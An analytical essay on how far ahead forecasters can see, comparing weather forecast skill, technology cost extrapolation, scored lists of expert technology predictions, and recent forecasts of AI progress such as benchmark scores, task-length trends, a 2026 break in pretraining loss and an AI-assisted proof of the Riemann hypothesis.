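Weather forecasters can measure how far ahead they can see, because they make forecasts every day for many lead times and know within a few weeks how each one turned out. To find their prediction horizon, they sort old forecasts by lead time, compare the errors at each lead time with those of a simple baseline, and find the lead time at which their advantage becomes too small to matter. Technology forecasts take much longer to check, but a few researchers have done something similar with old price records and lists of predictions.

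### How meteorologists measure their horizon

Forecast skill is how much better a forecast does than a baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecast error ÷ baseline error)

For weather, the baseline is often the average for the place and time of year. In an invented example, the average for early May in Paris is typically wrong by 4 degrees. If three-day forecasts are typically wrong by 1 degree, their skill is 75 percent. If fourteen-day forecasts are also wrong by 4 degrees, their skill is zero, because they are no more accurate than the average.

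*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) describes another common measure. Meteorologists calculate the correlation between the forecast and actual departures from the seasonal average in the pressure pattern about five kilometers up. They count a forecast as useful if the correlation is above 60 percent and as highly accurate if it is above 80 percent.

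The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) publishes a prediction horizon as one of its main scores, the number of days before the correlation between its forecasts and the observed weather drops to 80 percent. Another is the lead time at which the skill of temperature forecasts for the air above Europe drops below 25 percent. ECMWF reported that this lead time passed ten days for the first time in 2024.

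Even with such careful measurement, the weather has no single prediction horizon, and forecasters can give less detail the further ahead they predict. Bauer and colleagues put the limit at hours to days for small-scale events, one to two weeks for severe weather, about a month for large-scale patterns, and about a season for the circulation of the whole atmosphere. In 2012, forecasters predicted Hurricane Sandy's unusual path eight days ahead, and they can predict three or four months ahead the sea temperatures that follow an El Niño.

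The weather horizon has also moved. Forecasts for three to ten days ahead have improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as good as a five-day forecast in 2005. Simmons and Hollingsworth's *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction* reports a gain of about a day over ten years in the northern hemisphere and a similar gain in only three years in the southern. The southern gain came from forecasters learning to make better use of satellite data, which matter most where there are few weather stations, and not from the atmosphere becoming easier to predict.

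Missing observations can spoil a forecast on the other side of the world. In February 2014, six-day forecasts for Europe were badly wrong, and researchers traced much of the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind measurements. When they reran the forecast and nudged the model toward the true conditions there, the error over Europe fell by about half.

New methods can move the horizon quickly. In 2025, ECMWF began running machine-learning models alongside its physics-based ones. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the machine-learning models typically cut errors in forecasts several days ahead by 5 to 15 percent. For rain and snow, they added half a day to a day of lead time, which would have taken five to ten years at the old rate of a day per decade.

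Nobody knows how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenged the usual limit of about two weeks with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. For dates in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until the model's forecasts matched the weather that had followed. The best of these forecasts stayed above the 60 percent threshold for 27.5 days on average and remained detectably better than ordinary forecasts for 33 days.

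No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting conditions required knowing the later weather. The adjustments also partly made up for GraphCast's faults. They cut its errors at ten days by 86 percent, but when Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a different model, the improvement peaked at 21 percent, four days ahead. Still, their experiment suggests that some of the apparent natural limit on forecasting may come from imperfect knowledge of today's weather.

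Changes in forecasting methods make the prediction horizon for technology harder to use as a gauge of an approaching singularity. If the horizon had stayed at ten years since 1950 while methods improved, technology might still have become harder to predict. If the horizon had shrunk, the reason might be that forecasters had switched to worse methods.

Meteorologists can distinguish better forecasting from easier weather. ECMWF compares its current forecasts with those of an older system that it leaves unchanged, so a year of unusually predictable weather improves both and isn't mistaken for progress. To test whether technology is becoming harder to predict, a researcher could apply one fixed method to data from many different years and check whether its errors grow.

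### Forecasting the cost of technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the same method to forecast the costs of dozens of technologies, including transistors, solar modules, televisions, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each technology, and from every past year the data allowed, they forecast later costs using only the data available by that year, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

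"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, among them nuclear power and crude oil. Dropping them makes technology look somewhat more predictable than it was, since a forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. For several decades, for example, experts' forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three.

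The method assumes that the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, follows a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the average change per year, which is negative when costs are falling, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock has a permanent effect. If a silicon shortage makes solar modules 20 percent more expensive this year, the forecaster raises her forecasts for every later year by 20 percent.

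To forecast τ years ahead, she takes the average change over the past m years and continues it. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks arrive every year, and after τ years their combined variance is K²τ. She has also estimated μ from a limited record, so her estimate has a variance of K²/m, and the resulting error grows in proportion to the lead time, which contributes K²τ²/m. Adding the two gives

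variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

New shocks add more to the forecast error than misjudging the trend does until τ, the number of years ahead, equals m, the number of years of data. With twenty years of data, shocks are therefore the larger source of error in forecasts up to twenty years ahead, and the misjudged trend is the larger source beyond that.

Suppose that K is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar modules, and that the forecaster has twenty years of data. She wants to know how long she can be 95 percent sure of being within a factor of three of the true cost, in either direction. A 95 percent range extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, so she has to solve

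1.96 × 0.15 × √(τ + τ²/20) = ln 3

The prediction horizon is about 9.5 years. Accepting an error of up to a factor of ten extends it to about 26 years, and accepting a factor of a hundred extends it to about 61 years. The error grows smoothly with lead time, and there is no point at which prediction abruptly fails.

This is a fixed-distance limit. If μ and K don't change, she can forecast 9.5 years ahead in both 1990 and 2010. Longer records would extend this slightly, to 11 years with forty years of data.

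As with Moore's law, extending the trend beats a forecast of "no change" for as long as the trend holds. Solar modules have been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year. Measured by squared errors, the trend forecast for them has a skill of about 27 percent one year ahead, 72 percent ten years ahead and 80 percent twenty years ahead. Weather forecasts don't gain skill further ahead in this way, because temperatures stay within a familiar range and the seasonal average is never far off.

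### How well the cost model works

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 6,391 forecasts with lead times of up to twenty years. They based each forecast on only the five most recent yearly changes, so that even short records would yield many forecasts. The errors grew with lead time much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted.

The reason seems to be that shocks in neighboring years tend to go the same way. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. With the strength of the carryover, θ, set to 0.63, the model fitted the errors well at nearly every lead time. With twenty years of data, the variance is now about K²[1.86(τ + τ²/20) − 0.9], which shortens the forecaster's horizon from 9.5 years to about 6 for staying within a factor of three, and from 26 years to about 18 for staying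 within a factor of ten.

The results include forecasts that missed sharp breaks in some technologies' trends. Farmer and Lafond concluded that such breaks were "not so large and so common" as to make forecasting useless. On the whole, progress did not accelerate beyond what forecasters would have predicted by extending the trends. At the longest lead times, it tended to be slightly slower than the trends had suggested, though there were fewer data to judge by.

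Using information other than the date improves forecasts less than one might expect. Many analysts use experience curves, which relate a product's cost to the total amount that companies have made rather than to the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found experience curves only slightly more accurate. When one method's forecast for a technology was too optimistic, the other's usually was too, by a similar amount.

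Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier, a result they had no particular reason to expect. They suggest that investors may be accepting more risk for higher returns, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. The table applies their model, including the carryover of shocks, to five of their technologies, assuming twenty years of data for each and a tolerance of a factor of three.

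| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Horizon | Improvement expected within the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white televisions | 7% | 0.08 | 15 years | 2.9 times cheaper |
| Solar modules | 10% | 0.15 | 6 years | 1.8 times cheaper |
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 3 years | 4.4 times cheaper |
| DRAM (computer memory) | 36% | 0.38 | 1.5 years | 2 times cheaper |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | Less than 1 year | Less than 2.3 times cheaper |

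The prediction horizon for televisions is more than fifteen times as long as the one for DNA sequencing, but the amount of improvement that can be forecast within the horizon varies much less between technologies. This is roughly what we would expect if the rate of improvement limits the horizon. It is also some of the best evidence that fast change shortens foresight, though it compares different technologies instead of following one as it speeds up. It doesn't support the idea of a coming discontinuity, because each of these technologies improves at a steady average rate, whether its horizon is short or long.

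A forecaster can be 95 percent sure of the cost of transistors to within a factor of three for only three years ahead. This short horizon is compatible with the reputation of Moore's law. Over twenty years, a yearly fall of 39 percent makes transistors about 20,000 times cheaper. A forecaster who predicted that fall in advance but got the final cost wrong by a factor of ten would have failed by this standard, yet would still have foreseen one of the most important facts about the period.

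### Scoring the experts

Many important questions about technology have no price record from which to extrapolate. To find out how well people answer these questions, researchers have counted how many predictions on old lists came true.

The best-known list of technology forecasts is in *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who named a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, asked eight experts to grade these predictions on a five-point scale. About 45 percent counted as accurate. The best-rated predictions included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. Among the worst-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

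Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the predictions on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean they expected about that many to come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He also notes that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so it is hard to tell whether 45 percent is a good score.

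About 80 percent of the predictions about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 percent or less in every other field. Albright suggested that this was because computing was already becoming steadily more capable and cheaper by 1967. If so, the technology that most people expect to cause a singularity was the easiest to foresee over 33 years.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) examines 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020, taken from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of which was a novel. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army graded the predictions from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). The average grade was 0.76 overall, 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information, and 0.65 for physical ones such as weapons, armor and vehicles.

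Kott and Perconti concluded that "the long-term future of technology is not unknowable", but their standard was fairly generous. They counted a technology as available if any advanced country had a tested prototype, a commercial product or even an experimental version in use. They also removed the caveats from the original forecasts and graded them two years before 2020, so the graders had to judge some technologies early.

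Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported a much lower figure in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and the lead time affected its accuracy. According to Kott and Perconti's summary, 38 to 39 percent of the forecasts for up to ten years ahead were successful, but only 14 percent of those for eleven years or more.

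The gap between 14 and 76 percent probably comes mostly from the scoring. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen near the predicted date, within 30 percent of the lead time. Under this rule, a 1996 forecast that armies would have robot scouts by 2020 would be correct only if the robots arrived between about 2013 and 2027. If they arrived in 2005, Fye and colleagues would call the forecast a failure, while Kott and Perconti would give it full marks.

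It is often easier to predict whether a technology will arrive than when, as is also true of pandemics. Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment produced the most forecasts that eventually came true, while quantitative methods were best at predicting the date.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extended this work to forecasts about population, energy, the economy and other subjects, all made at least ten years ahead. Her team collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, could check 435 of them, and used 423 in the statistical analysis. Forecasts made ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20 years ahead all did better than uninformed guesses, and no group was more accurate than another.

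Mullins used the same 30 percent rule, so a ten-year forecast could be wrong by three years in either direction and still count as correct, and a thirty-year forecast by nine. Because the tolerance grows with the lead time, the results don't show that foresight stops getting worse after ten years. A meteorologist who allowed an error of one degree for tomorrow and ten degrees for a day next week might also seem equally accurate at both lead times. To measure a horizon, researchers need to use the same tolerance at every lead time.

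### Hit rates without a baseline

The biggest weakness of these studies is that it is hard to tell how difficult the predictions were. Someone who predicted only that the world would still have airplanes in 2000 would have scored 100 percent. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in the record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He concluded that there was little to learn, partly because the studies, including Mullins's, which his own organization had commissioned, had no convincing baseline.

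Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and many of their predictions were too vague to check. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody defined "reliable" at the time, although meteorologists can measure how many days ahead their forecasts keep a correlation of 60 percent.

One of the few long-range studies with a natural baseline is about mental health care. As Kott and Perconti describe it, researchers in 1981 considered 18 possible developments over the next thirty years and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions (72 percent) were right. Coin tossing would do at least that well about one time in twenty, so the result is probably better than chance, but the sample is very small.

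The psychologist Philip Tetlock solved the baseline problem for political and economic forecasts by giving experts a fixed set of answers to choose from. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, contract or stay the same, random guessing is right a third of the time. People often cite his results as evidence that expert foresight falls to the level of chance after about five years. Muehlhauser found that accuracy was closer to chance for long-term forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, than for short-term ones, one or two years ahead, but the drop was smaller than he had assumed.

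Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that such experts could predict anything ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". His 2005 book could barely test this, because few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by then and none of the 25-year ones had. In addition, his questions were about elections, growth rates and wars, which may well have a shorter prediction horizon than computer chip prices.

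Another weakness of hit rates is that they count failed predictions but leave out developments that nobody predicted. If the military writers of the 1990s had missed the five most important weapons of 2020, their average would still have been 0.76. Kott and Perconti consider this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. It matters a great deal for the singularity because a hit rate would not reveal a prediction wall like the one that troubled science fiction writers, who couldn't imagine what was coming.

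### Has foresight become shorter?

As Hanson's argument about a special date implied, testing the prediction horizon as a measure means comparing forecasts made in different decades with the same lead time. None of these studies does that directly, and comparing one study with another is only a rough test.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) examines the oldest set of forecasts, which Americans made in those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical experts were at best slightly more accurate than other people, and predictions about the effects of technology were less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

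The most recent set is Kurzweil's predictions from 1999. Volunteers from the LessWrong community graded them, and Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) summarizes the results. The volunteers judged 42 percent of 172 claims about 2009 to be true, but only 24 percent of 105 claims about 2019. Kurzweil wrote all the claims at the same time, so the drop reflects the longer lead time rather than a change in foresight over the years.

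| Forecasts made | Subject | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1940 | Technology and its effects (Wise) | Various | Less than half correct |
| 1967 | Innovations by 2000 (Albright) | 33 years | About 45% correct |
| 1981 | Mental health care (Kott and Perconti) | 30 years | 72% correct |
| 1991–2000 | Military technology in 2020 (Kott and Perconti) | 20 to 29 years | Average score of 76% |
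| 1999 | Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 (Letters from Prometheus) | 20 years | 24% correct |

The forecasts show no clear decline in foresight. The military forecasts were much more accurate than Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list, but they faced an easier test. Kurzweil's were far less accurate than the list, but he is an unusually bold forecaster.

Comparing similar subjects is a little fairer. Predictions about computers and communication in the 1967 list were about 80 percent correct, and those about information technology in the military list averaged 87 percent. For other technologies, the figures were 50 percent or less in the 1967 list and 65 percent in the military one. The later forecasts had shorter lead times and more generous graders, so these differences may not reflect better forecasting. Still, the military writers' accuracy over twenty years or more would be surprising if the horizon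 had shrunk from several decades to a few years by the 1990s, as some of the people quoted earlier believed.

The essay *the future is not what it used to be* (1998), on the economist John Kay's website, argues that someone in the 1960s who projected the pace of progress in materials, transport, medicine and ways of living would have expected far more change than there was. They would have expected too little only in electronics. If accelerating change were what limited foresight, forecasters would mostly fail by expecting too little change.

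A list of predicted innovations, such as Kahn and Wiener's, is bound to make forecasters look too optimistic, because items usually fail when the innovation does not arrive. Studies that compare predicted dates with actual ones can find errors in both directions. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, and Mullins found the same for the longer-term forecasts in her study. Kurzweil usually expected things too early, and many of his failed predictions for 2009 had come true by 2020.

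Farmer and Lafond's price records would allow a better test. Someone could use their method to make ten-year forecasts from data up to 1960, then up to 1970, and so on, and see whether the errors grow. Farmer and Lafond combined the forecasts from all years, so their results don't show this. They did find that using more years of past data made the forecasts more accurate, up to the sixteen years they examined most closely. If the rates of improvement had been changing quickly, the older data would have been misleading and should have made the forecasts worse.

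Even this test would be weaker than it sounds. Many of the chemical price series come from a book published in 1972, so they can't show what has happened since. Forecasts from neighboring years also share most of their errors, because a shock in 1985 would affect every ten-year forecast made between 1975 and 1984. The 37 years of data on computer memory yield dozens of ten-year forecasts but only three ten-year periods that don't overlap.

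## What AI forecasts of recent years show about the horizon

Most people who expect a singularity expect AI to cause it, so if the prediction horizon shortens as it approaches, forecasts about AI should get worse first. These forecasts are also fairly easy to check, because many concern a published test score and have lead times of a year or less.

Some recent AI forecasts have been badly wrong. Days before a mathematician and an AI model proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, forecasters expected a proof to take about nine more years. But an error that large does not by itself show that the proof was beyond the prediction horizon.

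### Bias, spread and lack of skill

Suppose AI models score 20 percent on a test one year and 60 percent the next, and nearly every forecaster had predicted 45 percent. Those forecasts were biased, because they were all too low, but they were still useful. Their typical error was 15 points, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40, so their skill was 62.5 percent.

If the forecasts ran from 25 to 95 percent, their spread was too wide to help anyone who wants a single answer, but the middle forecast could have been exactly right.

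If the typical forecast was 100 percent, it was wrong by 40 points and did no better than a prediction of no change. The score was beyond the forecasters' prediction horizon only in this case.

A consistent bias can even help forecasters once they know about it, because those who always come out 15 points too low can add 15 points next time. A wide spread of forecasts may also reflect the forecasters more than the world. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which Philip Tetlock co-wrote, describes a panel of 339 experts who answer monthly questions about AI. About half of the spread in their forecasts comes from experts disagreeing with one another, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. Evidence could settle many of those disagreements without AI itself becoming any easier to predict.

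### Forecasts one year ahead

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 responded. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median predictions with the results. The last column below, which is not in the original, gives their skill against a baseline of "no change".

| Question | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Direction of error | Skill |
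|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | High | 73% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Low | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Low | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard math problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly low | 98% |
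| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Low | 44% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | High | Negative |

The forecasters had skill on all five tests, but how much depends on the starting score used to measure it. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best SWE-bench score to 71.7 percent around the time of the survey. With that as the starting score, the forecasters' skill on SWE-bench falls to 23 percent.

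"No change" is also an easy baseline to beat when scores rise every year. Epoch AI thinks the forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because forecasters didn't extend the existing trend, so a simple extrapolation might have been more accurate.

Revenue is the clearest case of bias. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, since the three companies' real rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold. Even tripling the correct starting figure gives only $19.2 billion.

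Public concern was the only subject on which the forecasters did worse than a prediction of no change. Their error was nearly eight times as large. They expected AI to alarm the public far more than it did, which fits Wise's finding that people forecast technologies more accurately than they forecast the effects of those technologies.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for autonomy and 30 percent for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50 percent to every question. This result doesn't show that the forecasters had any skill, but three questions are too few to rule it out.

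Half the participants expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They predicted the 2025 test scores about as well as those who expected such machines later. Accurate forecasts one year ahead are therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast five or ten years ahead.

A few forecasts with longer lead times have come due. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel, held a tournament for 169 people, including subject experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent forecasting records). The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both groups underestimated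 AI progress on three tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

Not everyone underestimated AI. When Phan and colleagues introduced a very hard test called *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. They thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of that year. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2 percent with tools. Phan and colleagues gave no probability, so nobody can score their forecast properly, but it was much closer to what happened than a prediction of no change.

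A single surprising miss is weak evidence either way, because about one in five of a forecaster's 80 percent predictions should fail even if they are well judged. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews ten predictions for that year. One, made with 80 percent confidence, was that AI models would still be unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult video game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. By June a model had finished one of the Pokémon games in about 50 hours.

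### When trends hold and when they break

Much of the debate about AI progress concerns the "time horizon", a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete, not how far ahead people can foresee. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) mentions that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, which means that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR's time horizon can rise while the prediction horizon shrinks, so "task length" is a less confusing name for it here.

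METR originally found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled every seven months. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared this trend with several models from 2025 and found that they reached the predicted lengths one to three months early. A model that is three months early can complete tasks about 35 percent longer than the trend predicted, which is a fairly small error for a quantity that more than triples in a year.

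Then the pace increased. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer doubling time at about 3.5 months, although its author expected a return to a slower pace. If progress doubles every 3.5 months and a forecaster still assumes seven, then after t months her forecast is too low by a factor of

2^(t/3.5) ÷ 2^(t/7) = 2^(t/7)

This reaches three, the tolerance used earlier for solar modules, after about 11 months, which would be the prediction horizon of a forecaster who missed the change.

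The expert panel seems to have made this mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. At that time the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability, and the median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

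Extending the seven-month doubling trend to the end of December gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or about 3.4 hours, which is almost exactly the experts' median forecast. Their forecast was therefore much more accurate than assuming no change, but no more accurate than assuming the old trend would continue.

Other measures of AI progress also follow fairly straight lines with an occasional change in slope. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time companies started training models to reason step by step. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, also from Epoch AI, found a speedup around then in three of four measures, while a single straight line fits the fourth best.

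nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread with posts from 2026, argues that the industry has not sped up repeatedly. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company's progress was roughly linear before and after. He suspects that both breaks came from the same advance in training, which reached Anthropic later. In that case someone extending a straight line would have made good forecasts for years at a time and missed badly once.

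In its own assessment of Anthropic, however, METR estimates that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR attributes most of the speedup to AI helping with AI research. If the speedup came from a single advance in training, forecasters could learn to extrapolate from the new, faster trend. But if AI's help with research keeps growing as AI improves, each new trend will soon be out of date.

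These disagreements affect how people judge *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In late 2025 the scenario looked too fast. According to *sorenj's Shortform*, the scenario's lead author had lengthened his own timeline, though task length was still close to the predicted path. A year later, Mowshowitz estimated that actual progress was several months ahead of the scenario.

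After a year and a half, the scenario was thus off by only months, sometimes too early and sometimes too late, which suggests that the general pace of AI progress was foreseeable at that lead time. But someone replying to sorenj pointed out that this was the easy part to predict, as the scenario's authors had said. Forecasters also disagree most about the later part. In February 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa simplified the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that AI research would be almost completely automated in about 2032, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*.

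### The break in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break is in a measure of how well AI models predict text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to guess the next word or piece of a word. Its loss is

loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p

where N is the number of pieces in a test text and p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A lower loss means better predictions.

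In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

A forecaster who kept extending the old line after February would have predicted only 14 percent of the actual fall (0.022 ÷ 0.156). Her skill against a forecast of "no change" would also have been 14 percent, so the old line was only slightly better than that baseline.

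In the nine months after the break, the loss fell by about 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. This is a large change, but well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for a discontinuity.

The break may also be smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models split text into pieces, which would make older and newer losses hard to compare. OpenAI says it tested on a small amount of text. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible.

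Much of the rest may have an ordinary explanation. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that a model known as Spud then brought two years of research into use at once in about March 2026. On this view, the slow stretch was as unusual as the fast one. Averaged since late 2022, the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, which is about twice the rate before the break rather than seven times.

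If gw is right, how far ahead someone could see depended on what they knew about OpenAI. An outsider extrapolating the trend would have expected the slow decline to continue, while an employee who knew that two years of work was about to produce results could have expected a sharp drop. No failed forecasts would have warned the outsider, because the old trend line fitted well until February. This resembles the nuclear case, in which physicists foresaw the bomb but someone extrapolating the trend in explosives would not have.

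A break in loss also doesn't have to mean a break in what AI can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indexes show no matching break. METR hypothesizes that the mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

Forecasts of a model's loss and forecasts of its abilities can have very different horizons. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. This forecast leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a perfect forecast of the loss curve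 would not have shown that a model would solve a famous mathematics problem that year.

### The mathematics of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs the day after the announcement and confirmed it.

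In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize.

Several groups had forecast these events. The expert panel considered them in August and September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), and a summary by Victoria Bazir gives the panel's figure for 2030. In *Next Millennium Prize Problem solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) had asked users of Metaculus, a website that pools people's forecasts, whether AI would solve the next of these problems. The site also carried forecasts of when the problem would be solved. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) collected later estimates, including one by the mathematician Terence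 Tao.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Forecast | Time until it happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aug.–Sept. 2025 | Expert panel | 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 that AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium problem | About 1 year | Probably too low |
| About Nov. 2025 | Metaculus | Next Millennium problem solved in 2031 | 10 months | About 5 years late |
| About Nov. 2025 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2059 | 1 year | 33 years late |
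| July 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis resolved in the 2040s | 4 months | At least 14 years late |
| Oct. 2026 | Tao | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2050 | 1 month | 24 years late |
| Nov. 2026 | Metaculus | Riemann hypothesis resolved in 2035 | Days | 9 years late |

Every error is in the same direction, so these forecasts were heavily biased. To find out whether they also lacked skill, we need a baseline. A crude one for old problems assumes that a problem open for N years has an even chance of staying open for another N. In late 2025 the Riemann hypothesis had been open for 166 years, so this rule gives it about a 0.6 percent chance of being resolved within the next year.

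Someone who expects a proof by 2059, and thinks every year until then equally likely, gives it about 2 percent a year, compared with about 7 percent for someone who expects it by 2035. Hanson judges forecasters by how much probability they gave to what turned out to be true. By that standard, the Metaculus forecasters did several times better than the baseline, even though they were off by decades. Their forecasts also moved in the right direction as the proof approached. However, this is only one event, and anyone wildly optimistic about AI would have scored even better.

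The panel's forecast looks worse by this standard. The panel gave a 20 percent chance by the end of 2030, which is about 4 percent a year. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Millennium problems in the first 25 years after the prizes were announced, which is also 4 percent a year. A forecaster who ignored AI would have given about the same chance of someone solving one in 2026, though she wouldn't have known that AI would be involved.

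It has always been hard to predict when someone will prove a particular theorem. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem astonished mathematicians in 1993 because he had worked on it in secret for seven years. A forecaster in 1992 could have predicted a date decades too late, as many did in 2026 for the Riemann hypothesis, so that case alone doesn't show that the horizon has shrunk.

It does illustrate Popper's point about new knowledge. In August 2026, after Claude had made progress on a related question about prime numbers, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged the Riemann hypothesis no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge traces his proof to an advance that OpenAI announced on October 6, and he and Claude finished it on November 16. Nobody outside the companies could have accounted for that advance in September.

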